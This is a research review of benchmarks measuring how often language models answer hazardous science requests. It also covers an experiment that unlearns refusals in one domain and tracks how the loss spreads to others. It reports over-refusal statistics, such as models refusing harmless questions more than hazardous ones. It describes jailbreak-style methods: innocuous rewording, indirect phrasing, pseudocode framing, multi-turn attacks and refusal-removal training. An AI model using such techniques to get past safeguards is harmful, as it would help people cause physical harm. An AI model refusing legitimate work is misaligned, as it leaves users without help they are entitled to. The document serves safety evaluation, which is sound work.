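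Many of these terms are familiar words, so the researchers looked up technical synonyms. For example, PubChem, a public database of chemicals, listed 91 other names for TNT, including systematic names and trade names. The researchers then put the terms into templates, some from AdvBench and some that people wrote with real incidents in mind.

The resulting set of prompts was large but repetitive, so an algorithm varied it in rounds. GPT-4o-mini rewrote existing prompts, using a random sample of general harmful requests as inspiration. It had to keep the technical term and avoid alarming words, so that the new prompt would look innocent to a layperson but not to an expert. Three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) answered each new prompt, and the safety classifier LlamaGuard counted the harmful answers. If several prompts about a term produced no harmful answers from any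 model, the researchers excluded those prompts. They reasoned that stronger models would probably refuse them too or not know the answer.

Without some correction, a few productive terms would have dominated the set. The algorithm treats a term as covered once a single prompt about it has drawn harmful answers from all three models, and each round picks terms at random from those not yet covered. It then picks one of the term's existing prompts to rewrite, with probability

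P(*p*) = (*s*(*p*) + 1) / Σ (*s*(*p*′) + 1)

where *s*(*p*) is the number of small models, from 0 to 3, that answered prompt *p* harmfully, and the sum runs over all prompts for that term. If a term has three prompts with scores of 0, 1 and 2, their chances are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Successful prompts are more likely to produce variants, but every prompt keeps some chance.

Finally, the researchers sampled 500 prompts for each science and inspected them by hand. GPT-4.1 rated 28% of the finished prompts as easy to understand, with the hazard named in plain language. Only 9.8% needed professional knowledge to understand, although 57% needed graduate-level or similar expertise to answer. Most of the prompts therefore resemble questions from a student in the field more than questions from a specialist.

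### How the small models bias the set

Validation on small models raises the unsafe-response rate because it removes requests that even weakly guarded models refuse. GPT-4.1's unsafe-response rate of 50.3% was measured on questions about terms that had already got past the safeguards of at least one other model, so it is a poor guide to how often GPT-4.1 would answer dangerous questions in general.

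The filter can also shrink differences between domains. Suppose a model would answer 30% of all candidate questions in one domain and 60% in another, and the small models would answer every question that the model answers. If the filter removes half the candidates in the first domain and a tenth in the second, the model's rates on the finished benchmark are 30/50 (60%) and 60/90 (67%), so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 7. The true gaps between sciences may therefore be wider than SOSBench shows. Publishing the share of candidates removed from each domain would let readers correct for this.

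Researchers studying the spread of unsafe behaviour often alter small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B. This model will start with a high unsafe-response rate on SOSBench because its own unsafe answers helped decide which questions were kept. The rate therefore has little room to rise, which distorts the transfer ratio. Some of those unsafe answers also happened by chance in a single run, so the unaltered model can seem safer on a second run. Researchers should therefore measure a new baseline on the finished set instead of relying on scores from the filtering stage.

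On a benchmark of specialist questions, a model may give a safe answer only because it doesn't know a dangerous one. Jiang and colleagues asked five models whether they could answer harmless questions about the terms in the benchmark, and attributed most of the safe answers to refusal rather than ignorance. This evidence is weak because models can overestimate what they know.

### Unsafe answers by domain

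GPT-5 judged the answers against a written policy. The researchers had labelled up to 1,200 answers, leaving out those they were unsure about, and GPT-5 agreed with 85% of their labels. The table gives the unsafe-response rates for eight of the 26 models. The averages in the last row were recalculated from the published rates for all 26.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Medicine | Pharmacology | Physics | Psychology | Overall |
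|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 5.6% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% | 11.0% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 33.2% | 41.8% | 10.4% | 14.2% | 20.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.8% | 23.8% | 42.6% | 65.2% | 24.0% | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4% | 34.2% | 49.2% | 63.4% | 46.6% | 29.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 31.4% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 41.0% | 49.8% | 50.3% |
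| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.0% | 56.0% | 73.4% | 92.6% | 67.8% | 73.4% | 71.9% |
| Grok-3 | 89.4% | 63.8% | 86.0% | 95.4% | 80.4% | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 83.4% | 80.6% | 96.4% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 84.9% |
| Average of 26 models | 45.7% | 41.7% | 55.5% | 68.4% | 44.1% | 45.7% | 50.2% |

(The paper's conclusion gives 79.1% for DeepSeek-R1, but the six domain rates average 84.9%.)

Pharmacology had the highest rate for 24 of the 26 models. The exceptions were o4-mini, which did worst on medicine, and Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning, which did worst on chemistry. GPT-4.1's rate was 31.4% in chemistry and 85.0% in pharmacology. A gap that large cannot be due to chance, because with 500 questions per domain the 95% margin of error is at most 4.4 points. A small part of the gap may come from the judge, if it is stricter in some fields than in others.

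Jiang and colleagues suggest that models are less safe in domains that earlier benchmarks covered less. This is plausible, but the choice of terms offers another explanation. Requests are more harmful in some domains than in others, so the domain averages reflect both how harmful the requests are and how well a model is guarded. The chemistry terms are substances with the highest hazard ratings, many of them explosive. The pharmacology terms include medicines from Schedule III, a US category for drugs with accepted medical uses and low to moderate potential for abuse. A developer might reasonably allow more discussion of those medicines than of explosives. In biology, medicine and psychology, most of the terms are names of illnesses, and some of the prompts ask for misleading health advice, such as a guide that promotes home remedies for a skin infection.

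### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models were not consistently safer. In a family of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the unsafe-response rate fell steadily from 94.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 87.8% at 70 billion. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the rate stayed roughly level and rose slightly at the largest size. Of two Qwen3 models, the larger had a rate of 83.8% and the smaller 79.9%. Jiang and colleagues' hypothesis, which fits these figures, is that larger models have both more hazardous knowledge and stronger refusal training, so the rate depends on which grows faster.

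Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, substantially lowered the rate for some models, from 42.7% to 14.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.7% to 10.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Allowing still more reasoning raised the rate for two models whose reasoning users can read but slightly lowered it for two whose reasoning is hidden. Much of this difference arose because the judge treated visible reasoning as part of the answer, so longer reasoning gave it more text in which to find dangerous detail, even though the final answers became slightly safer. Comparisons between reasoning models and others are also uneven, because reasoning models could write ten times as much.

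The researchers tested six models with extra scientific training, and none was especially safe. BioMistral, a biomedical model, had an overall rate of 91.5%, higher than any of the 26 general models. Further training on scientific text may have made it less likely to refuse, or its makers may never have trained it much to refuse. The results don't show which, because they include no scores for the models before they specialised.

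The six specialist models' weakness in safety seems to be general rather than confined to the subject of their training. If specialist training mainly damaged safety in its own subject, each model should be least safe there. But all six were least safe in pharmacology, as most general models were. BioMistral gave unsafe responses least often in medicine (85.6%), and ChemDFM, a chemistry model, did so least often in chemistry (45.4%, against 59.3% overall).

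Jiang and colleagues also used the benchmark to test RMU, an unlearning method meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Mixtral's unsafe-response rate fell from 79.2% to 57.2% in biology but only from 67.0% to 65.8% in chemistry, although chemistry was also a target. In the four other sciences it rose by about one point on average. A second model, Zephyr, showed a similar but weaker pattern. In Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, refusal examples from one category made a model safer in many others. The difference is not surprising, because removing knowledge of one subject does not train a model to refuse questions about another.

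### Scoring how much harm an answer could do

SOSBench treats all unsafe answers equally, so a promotional guide to a quack remedy counts as much as working instructions for an explosive. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with a graded score. Its 2,400 hazardous questions cover SOSBench's six sciences and six more fields: computer science, sociology, environmental science, economics, law, and agriculture and food science. In fields that deal with physical substances, the questions are based on 1,548 regulated substances; in the others, they are based on cases such as cyberattacks and financial crises. Language models wrote the questions about particular stages of misuse and the practical obstacles at each stage, and human annotators inspected every question.

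The score for an answer is

*S* = *H* × *R* × (*E* + *N*) / 8

*H* is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5, based on how strictly the law controls the subject and how hostile the apparent purpose is. *R* is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. *E*, from 1 to 4, measures whether somebody could carry out the instructions, and *N*, also from 1 to 4, measures how much the answer adds to what is easy to find publicly. An answer to a level-4 question with *E* = 3 and *N* = 2 scores 4 × (3 + 2)/8, or 2.5.

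Separating *E* from *N* made the experts more consistent. Three doctoral researchers in the relevant field scored each of 173 sampled answers, and their agreement was 0.81 for *E* and 0.77 for *N*, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.57 when they gave a single overall harm rating. The automated version of the score is also better at detecting answers that would not work. When Li and colleagues changed critical values in dangerous answers so that the procedures would fail, the average score fell by 27%, while scores from methods that gave a single overall rating barely changed with the same judge model.

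The formula gives severity too much weight. A vague answer containing only common knowledge scores 1.25 on a level-5 question, while a complete and novel answer to a level-1 question scores at most 1. Most of the severity labels came from a vote of three language models, but domain experts gave the same level on 91% of 360 sampled questions and differed by one level on the rest.

SciHazard also has 600 harmless questions, which use the same alarming terms but ask about detection, defence or emergency treatment. Four of the 31 systems show why these are needed:

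| Model | Refused, hazardous | Refused, harmless | Difference | Harm score, all questions | Harm score, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% | +65.4 | 0.60 | 3.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 54.7% | −1.0 | 1.33 | 2.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% | −20.3 | 0.90 | 1.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% | −7.2 | 1.44 | 1.78 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of the harmless questions than of the hazardous ones, and DeepSeek-R1 refused the two kinds about equally often, though both look moderately cautious when judged only on hazardous questions. GPT-5.4 rarely refused, but its answers were the least harmful of any ordinary chat model's, which a benchmark that recorded only refusals would miss. This is probably because OpenAI rewards safe partial answers, a practice Yuan and colleagues described for GPT-5. Relying on refusals has its own risk. When o3 was linked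 to a research agent that searches the web and plans its own steps, it refused only 45.0% of hazardous questions, and its score over all questions rose from 0.60 to 1.60.

DeepSeek-R1 refused more than half of SciHazard's hazardous questions but gave unsafe answers to 85% of SOSBench's. Refusal rates and unsafe-answer rates are different measures, but a gap this large shows that absolute rates have little meaning outside the benchmark that produced them.

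### Ambiguous and indirect questions

SOSBench and SciHazard both treat each question as either hazardous or harmless. Real laboratory questions are often neither, because the same advice could help a graduate student or a poisoner. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built DualChem around this problem in collaboration with a centre at NIST, the US standards agency. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions that chemists wrote about realistic tasks such as synthesis and purification. Each question has a single wording that could serve either an innocent or a malicious purpose.

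DualChem fixes two faults in SOSBench. Specialists wrote its questions, whereas SOSBench relied on a language model, and its scoring checks whether answers are correct. More than 30 models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. Help from a language model raised the scores of people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry from about 32% to 48%, so the assistance has some practical value. Models often identified questions as potentially dual-use, with both legitimate and harmful applications, but usually gave substantive answers anyway. This is hard to convert into an unsafe-response rate because the best response depends on who is asking.

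*RiskAtlas* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares openly and indirectly worded harmful requests in medicine, finance, law and education. It generated the requests from a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and the links between them, extracted from the public database Wikidata. For each concept, a language model wrote openly harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud and privacy. A second stage rewrote them in the indirect language of the field while trying to preserve their purpose. On average, six models gave harmful answers to 15.2% of the open requests and 61.6% of the indirect ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 8.0% to 57.0%.

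RiskAtlas is a better test of indirect wording than of deep expertise. Each indirect prompt is rewritten from an open one, so the benchmark can measure the effect of wording more directly than SOSBench can. But it repeats SOSBench's selection problem, because Zheng and colleagues kept rewriting each prompt until Llama-3.1-8B answered or the attempts ran out. They also relied on a model to judge whether each rewrite kept the original prompt's purpose. And they dropped concepts that few Wikipedia editions cover, which removes much of the obscure knowledge that only a specialist would have.

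The same experiment suggests that the effect of refusal training depends on the wording and subject of its examples. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on one set of 200 refusals at a time. It still answered 36.0% of the indirect prompts harmfully after training on AdvBench's requests, compared with 14.5% after training on RiskAtlas's open requests. The RiskAtlas requests cover the same concepts as the test, which may partly explain the better result.

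### The newest scores for chemistry and biology

The latest figures come from studies of single domains. For chemistry, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ChemGuard-MS*, asked 22 models for help making, preparing or obtaining 100 compounds from risk-related records and 200 comparison compounds that had shown no activity in toxicity tests. They labelled the answers by hand. The models gave substantive help with 74.8% of requests about the risk compounds and 90.5% of requests about the comparison compounds. For the risk compounds, the rate was 10% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 34% for GPT-5.5, 96% for Kimi K2.6 and between 94% and 100% for Claude models.

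As in DualChem, recognising a hazard did little to stop the models from helping. Models helped 73.2% of the time when they had mentioned a compound's legal status in answer to a separate question, compared with 77.8% when they had not, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Shao and colleagues classify their subject as chemistry, but 88.5% of the collection their compounds come from consists of pharmaceuticals and new recreational drugs. The collection overlaps more with SOSBench's pharmacology questions, where the average unsafe-response rate was 68.4%, than with its chemistry questions, which mostly cover explosives. Their 74.8% is also not quite an unsafe-response rate, because help with preparing or obtaining a medicine can be legitimate. Comparing domain scores across benchmarks therefore requires checking the questions as well as the domain labels.

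In biology, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three prompts. Each set asks for the same protein-design task with three different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one from a toxin or tightly regulated organism. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To measure whether a model refuses the right prompts, the paper uses Youden's *J*, the refusal rate on hazardous prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, at 0.79, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

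The three-way match removes differences in the task, but the highest tier is defined by the protein's origin, not by what the user could do with the result. One prompt in that tier is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein might be useful in an antidote or a detector, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse. Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 prompts that any model should refuse, and three models failed even on those.

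Anthropic's models had about 21 times the odds of refusing in this study. The researchers attribute this more to the service through which users reach the models than to the models themselves. In the chemistry study, Claude models almost always helped. The two studies used different questions and routes of access, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that one developer's protections can be very strict in one domain and loose in another.

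### The same topic in a different form

Domains differ in how people naturally ask about them, and the form of a request can affect its score as much as the subject. In the TechHazardQA experiment, four models answered questions in seven technology-related domains, first in prose and then as pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. These are the shares of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful, from *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?*:

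| Domain | Llama-2-13b, prose | Llama-2-13b, pseudocode | Mixtral, prose | Mixtral, pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | 10.5% | 48.7% | 84.9% | 60.5% |
| Nuclear technology | 2.7% | 41.5% | 85.2% | 70.5% |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 7.7% | 40.2% | 85.8% | 71.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 14.2% | 61.6% | 89.0% | 76.4% |
| Finance | 10.0% | 48.2% | 85.8% | 60.7% |
| Social media | 8.2% | 48.0% | 87.6% | 73.6% |
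| Health and pharmacology | 14.8% | 41.7% | 90.6% | 73.2% |

Llama-2-13b's rate of harmful responses rose by at least 26.9 points in every domain when the form changed from prose to pseudocode, more than twice the gap between its safest and least safe domains in prose. The domains also changed order, with health and pharmacology going from the least safe in prose to the third safest in pseudocode. A benchmark that tested pharmacology in prose and cybersecurity in pseudocode would make the difference between them look several times larger than it is. For Mixtral, which had little safety training, prose was the more harmful form.

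Some of the increase for Llama may come from the judge. One printed example, on genetic engineering, consists of toy functions that would do nothing if run, and it would get a very low score under a measure that includes usefulness, like SciHazard's. The pseudocode prompts also added a list of programming steps, so the wording of the request changed along with the format of the answer.

*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) varied the task more widely. It put 1,442 harmful queries to 13 models as direct requests, then asked the same models to choose the better of a safe and a harmful answer, or to say whether a given answer was safe. Llama-3-8B failed on 2.1% of the direct requests and 66.1% of the multiple-choice questions, while Qwen1.5-14B failed on 0.1% and 8.2% respectively. The gap between the two models was therefore much larger on multiple choice than on direct requests. Some of the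 multiple-choice failures did not involve a preference for harmful answers. Nearly half of Llama-2-13b's were incoherent replies, mostly refusals to take part.

Differences between domains can largely disappear over a multi-turn conversation. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on a 300-question version of SOSBench, where its unsafe-response rate ranged from 14% in chemistry to 80% in pharmacology. When an automated attacker worked up to the same requests over several turns, the rate rose to between 86% and 98% in every domain.

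### Designing questions to compare domains

Researchers who use such a benchmark to study spread should make sure that questions in different domains are about equally severe. SOSBench's mixture of explosives and Schedule III medicines makes its pharmacology result hard to interpret, whereas SciHazard's severity levels would let researchers limit comparisons to questions of the same level. Researchers also have to check that each question is hazardous. Mou and colleagues found that HarmfulQA included questions that were not clearly harmful, and kept only 244 from it.

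The models that filter the questions should be unrelated to the models under test. Llama-3.1-8B helped select the questions for both SOSBench and RiskAtlas, so it is a poor choice for a before-and-after experiment on either.

Harmless comparison questions should share the vocabulary of the hazardous ones. Otherwise a model can score well by reacting to alarming words, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals on SciHazard suggest some models do. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) goes further by placing the danger in attached data, such as a sequence file, so that it becomes clear only when the model analyses the data. The benchmark has 61 routine and 46 hazardous biology tasks, written by 14 experts.

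Each domain also needs the same mixture of forms. The simplest way to ensure this is to write every question in every form, as in TechHazardQA, and compare domains within one form at a time. SOSBench does not ensure this. Across the whole benchmark, 37% of prompts ask for a piece of writing and 24% ask for instructions, but these shares may differ between sciences.

Finally, one judge should score all the domains, and specialists should check its labels. Mou and colleagues had four judges label the answers of six models. Llama-2-7b's failure rate was 10.5% according to LlamaGuard and 29.3% according to Claude 3, yet all four judges ranked the six models in the same order. It is unknown whether they would also have agreed on the order of domains, and they might not if one of them is more accurate on medicine than on physics. SciHazard's annotators needed about an hour and a half per answer,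 so one expert would need over 100,000 hours to check the answers of 31 systems to all 2,400 questions. Checking a modest sample from every domain is feasible.

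## Removing refusal in one domain and testing seven

The NicheHazardQA experiment pooled all the untouched domains into a single rate, which could hide serious damage to one of them. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) reported each domain separately. They trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Mistral and Qwen, to stop refusing in one domain, then measured refusal in that domain and six others. They call the loss of refusals in the other six "emergent misalignment", a looser use of the term than usual.

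How far the loss of refusals spread depended heavily on the training domain. After training on cybersecurity, Mistral lost many of its refusals in physical safety but few in the remaining five domains. After training on physical safety, both models lost refusals in all six other domains. The most likely reason is that the physical-safety questions were much more varied, though the experiment did not test this.

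### Why a developer would remove refusals

Some users have good reasons to ask questions that a general chat model refuses, such as network defenders who need to know how attacks work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders meet high refusal rates. OpenAI now sells vetted defenders separate models. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced a version in April that "lowers the refusal boundary" for legitimate security tasks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), a later version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0% of the requests in an internal test of advanced cybersecurity, compared with 1.5% for the general model it was built on. The announcement gives no refusal rates for other subjects, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more willing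 to help with weapons, for example.

Mushtaq and colleagues' main method for removing refusals is refusal unlearning, which needs only the refusals that the model itself writes. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on dangerous questions with full answers. This requires the developer to obtain the answers, and they used answers from models without safety training.

### How a model unlearns a refusal

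Researchers developed unlearning to make models forget private or copyrighted text. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that each step makes the unwanted text less likely. Its updates stay just as strong after the model has forgotten the text, and the model soon writes gibberish. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed a more stable method. They adapted direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by using only the rejected answers.

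Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives to a rejected answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The quantity that training reduces is

*L* = (2/*β*) log(1 + *r*ᵝ)

where *β* is a positive number that the researcher sets. Differentiating *L* shows that each step pushes against the answer as gradient ascent would, multiplied by a weight

*w* = 2*r*ᵝ / (1 + *r*ᵝ)

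At the start *r* is 1, so *w* is also 1. If *β* is 1, the weight falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The pressure therefore fades as the model forgets. With *β* close to zero, the weight stays near 1 for much longer and the method behaves like gradient ascent.

Mushtaq and colleagues used refusals as the rejected answers. For cybersecurity, they asked each model 1,400 questions from CyberSecEval, a benchmark of requests for help with cyberattacks. Mistral refused 620 and Qwen refused 700, and these refusals became the training set. For the other domain, which they call "safety" and define as physical safety, they used 637 questions from several public benchmarks.

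This method penalises the text of a refusal without specifying what the model should write instead. The researchers first applied it to Qwen using LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Qwen stopped using the usual wording of a refusal but was still, in effect, refusing. When a user asked whether to walk off the side of an apartment block, it replied with a short computer program that returned "False". It answered a question about putting a fork in a wall socket with a "403 Forbidden" web page. The researchers therefore trained all of Qwen's weights for the physical-safety intervention, and used LoRA for the other three combinations of model and domain.

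### Refusal rates in the seven domains

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, classified each answer as a refusal or not. It counted harmless answers to harmful questions as refusals, so the scores are closer to a rate of safe answers than to a strict refusal rate. For bias and toxicity, the score is the share of answers that the judge did not label biased or toxic.

The tables show these scores before and after unlearning, with the change in points in brackets. The changes and transfer ratios are calculated from the published scores.

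| Mistral | Before | After unlearning cybersecurity | Ratio | After unlearning physical safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% (−61.0) | – | 10.0% (−57.0) | 0.99 |
| Physical safety | 94.0% | 64.0% (−30.0) | 0.49 | 36.6% (−57.4) | – |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% (−2.0) | 0.03 | 39.5% (−57.0) | 0.99 |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99.0% (−1.0) | 0.02 | 96.5% (−3.5) | 0.06 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% (−6.2) | 0.10 | 16.7% (−29.2) | 0.51 |
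| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% (0.0) | 0.00 | 9.5% (−18.5) | 0.32 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% (+0.9) | −0.01 | 16.7% (−6.1) | 0.11 |

| Qwen | Before | After unlearning cybersecurity | Ratio | After unlearning physical safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 93.0% | 10.0% (−83.0) | – | 13.0% (−80.0) | 1.00 |
| Physical safety | 98.0% | 91.0% (−7.0) | 0.08 | 18.3% (−79.7) | – |
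| Bias | 100% | 94.5% (−5.5) | 0.07 | 62.0% (−38.0) | 0.48 |
| Toxicity | 100% | 100% (0.0) | 0.00 | 71.0% (−29.0) | 0.36 |
| Medical and legal | 41.7% | 41.7% (0.0) | 0.00 | 33.3% (−8.4) | 0.10 |
| Privacy | 32.0% | 32.0% (0.0) | 0.00 | 25.0% (−7.0) | 0.09 |
| Sensitive content | 35.0% | 24.6% (−10.4) | 0.13 | 7.0% (−28.0) | 0.35 |

After unlearning cybersecurity, Mistral lost 61 points in that domain and 30 points in physical safety, a ratio of about 0.5. The average loss over the six untouched domains was 6.4 points, a ratio of 0.10, close to the 0.08 in the NicheHazardQA experiment. That average alone would suggest that the damage barely spread, and would hide the 30-point fall in physical safety.

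Unlearning refusal in physical safety lowered Mistral's refusal by about 57 points in physical safety, cybersecurity and bias, so the ratio for cybersecurity and bias, which were not targeted, is about 1. Refusal in the toxicity domain fell by only 3.5 points. In Qwen, the same intervention lowered refusal by about 80 points in both physical safety and cybersecurity.

The comparison models, fine-tuned on harmful answers, showed the same asymmetry, so it is not specific to unlearning. In Mistral, the ratio was 0.32 from cybersecurity to physical safety and 0.73 in the other direction. Unlearning did little damage to general ability, lowering MMLU scores by about one point at most.

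The published percentages imply test sets of roughly 90 to 200 questions. Mistral's 30-point loss in physical safety has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is clearly real for that altered model. Qwen's 7-point loss is barely distinguishable from no change. The tables give one result per condition, so they don't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

The experiment also has no control model fine-tuned on harmless data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 84 of 138 harmless fine-tunes raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points, so any training might have caused some of the damage here. But the two Mistral interventions are partial controls for each other, because both used LoRA and about the same number of questions. If any training of this kind destroyed a model's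 caution about bias, both interventions should have done so, but the bias score fell by 2 points after one and by 57 after the other.

### Why one domain spread further

In each model, the two interventions caused similar losses in their own domains (61 and 57 points in Mistral, and 83 and 80 in Qwen), so the physical-safety intervention was not simply stronger.

The cybersecurity and physical-safety questions did differ in variety. The cybersecurity questions all came from two parts of one benchmark, so a model could learn an exception for that recognisable type of request. The physical-safety questions came from at least four benchmarks. GPT-3.5 sorted them, putting each question into exactly one category even when it fitted several. The full definition of the physical-safety category was "prompts that deal with physical safety", which covers both a request for bomb-making instructions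 and a question about a fork in a socket. A model trained to stop refusing such a mixture could more easily learn to stop refusing in general.

The kind of answer probably matters too. The right reply to the question about the fork is a warning, and the judge's rules count a warning as a refusal. Training against warnings as well as refusals may weaken a model's caution more broadly. Qwen's results on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, fit this explanation. Qwen originally declined 51.5% of them, compared with 47.0% after refusal was removed for cybersecurity and 10.5% after it was removed for physical safety. Mistral's rate fell much less after refusal was removed for physical safety, from 42.0% to 34.5%.

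However, changes may spread even without variety. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes the reverse intervention, strengthening refusal in one category of SORRY-Bench at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, strengthening refusal for health raised refusal across the whole benchmark from 54.5% to 87.0%. Strengthening it for crime, which covers many more of the prompts, had about the same effect. These figures are for harmful prompts only, so they could reflect a general tendency to refuse everything. Loss of refusal may also spread differently from a gain. Researchers could test the role of variety directly by unlearning refusal for one narrow kind of physical danger, and separately for a varied set of cybersecurity questions from several benchmarks. If variety is the cause, the asymmetry should shrink or reverse.

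Low starting scores explain some of the smaller ratios but not the asymmetry. Mistral originally refused only 28% of privacy questions, so the privacy ratio after the physical-safety intervention could not have exceeded 0.49. As a share of its original refusals, Mistral lost 66% in privacy and 64% in medical and legal questions, slightly more than the 61% it lost in physical safety, so refusals fell more evenly across these domains than the ratios suggest. But both interventions started from the same model, and unlearning cybersecurity removed none of the privacy refusals and only 14% of the medical and legal ones.

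The differences between test sets also affect comparisons between domains more than comparisons between interventions. The bias test, which concerns religion, has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' test, because a model scores worse if it merely becomes more likely to give definite answers. After the physical-safety intervention, one user asked Qwen which of two friends was a religious extremist. Qwen replied that the information was not definite, then suggested the Muslim friend. The answer is harmful, but it is not necessarily a sign of new hostility to Muslims.

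A model can pass the toxicity test without refusing, as long as it writes nothing toxic about women. Losing refusals may therefore lower the score only slightly, which would explain why Mistral's fell by only 3.5 points. It would less fully explain Qwen's fall of 29 points.

The paper's appendix lists the Do-Not-Answer benchmark among the sources of the physical-safety questions. The tests for privacy, for medical and legal questions, and for sensitive content also come from that benchmark, so shared wording could have increased the measured spread to those three domains. It cannot explain the large losses in cybersecurity and bias, whose tests come from other sources.

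The Qwen comparison is seriously confounded because its two interventions differed in both domain and training method. The broader damage after unlearning physical safety could come from full-model training, which changes all the weights. Mistral was trained with LoRA both times and still showed the asymmetry, so conclusions should rely mostly on the Mistral results.

The ratios could also have been quite different with more or less training. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate and number of passes by trial, and stopped before general ability fell too far. They compared Qwen's predictions for the first word of each answer with the original model's, and found that the difference in untouched domains grew as training on physical safety continued.

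### Putting the refusals back

Mushtaq and colleagues also tried to remove refusals in physical safety while keeping them elsewhere. They added refusals from the other domains to the training data, in equal proportions, along with harmless examples from Alpaca. They then trained the model towards these retained answers and away from its physical-safety refusals at the same time. They tried one, two and three retained examples for each refusal to be unlearned, and reported the best results.

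The table compares ordinary unlearning of physical safety with this repaired version. The share recovered is the part of the loss that the repair undid.

| Domain | Mistral: original → unlearned → repaired | Share recovered | Qwen: original → unlearned → repaired | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (target) | 94.0% → 36.6% → 40.9% | – | 98.0% → 18.3% → 16.1% | – |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% → 10.0% → 69.5% | All | 93.0% → 13.0% → 55.0% | 53% |
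| Bias | 96.5% → 39.5% → 56.5% | 30% | 100% → 62.0% → 70.0% | 21% |
| Toxicity | 100% → 96.5% → 94.0% | None | 100% → 71.0% → 83.0% | 41% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% → 16.7% → 26.0% | 32% | 41.7% → 33.3% → 37.5% | 50% |
| Privacy | 28.0% → 9.5% → 18.0% | 46% | 32.0% → 25.0% → 25.0% | None |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% → 16.7% → 33.3% | All | 35.0% → 7.0% → 12.3% | 19% |

The abstract describes the repair as restoring alignment "largely, if not fully", which is generous. Mistral recovered completely in cybersecurity and ended above its original score for sensitive content, but it regained less than a third of its loss on bias. Qwen regained about half of its loss in cybersecurity and on medical and legal questions, and less in every other domain.

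The same repair worked better when the researchers combined it with fine-tuning on harmful answers. Mistral's bias score ended at 96.0%, almost exactly its original level, while its refusal rate in physical safety was only 27.7%. This is possibly because refusals in different domains use much the same phrases. Unlearning trains the model to avoid those phrases, while the retained examples train it to use them. Fine-tuning avoids much of this conflict because it gives the model something else to write in response to questions about physical safety.

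Fine-tuning had its own drawbacks. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 71.7% to 63.0% in the repaired version, compared with 70.2% after repaired unlearning. The repaired Mistral refused 99.0% of the cybersecurity test, up from 67.0% originally. It declined only 11.5% of XSTest's harmless questions, so it had not started to refuse everything, but XSTest is a general test and might miss over-refusal of legitimate security questions.

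The repair used refusals from every domain tested, so the results don't show whether retained refusals would protect a domain the developer had left out. A developer who had not foreseen the damage would face this situation.

### Predicting the spread from overlap inside the model

Mushtaq and colleagues looked in the original model's internal representations for a way to predict which domains an intervention would damage, so that a developer would know which refusals to retain. They ran 200 prompts from each domain through the model and recorded the vector at the last word of each prompt in layer 5, an early layer where previous research suggested that the processing that determines refusal begins. For each of the two altered domains, they calculated a concept vector, the main direction along which that domain's vectors varied. They then measured how closely the other domains' prompts aligned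 with each concept vector.

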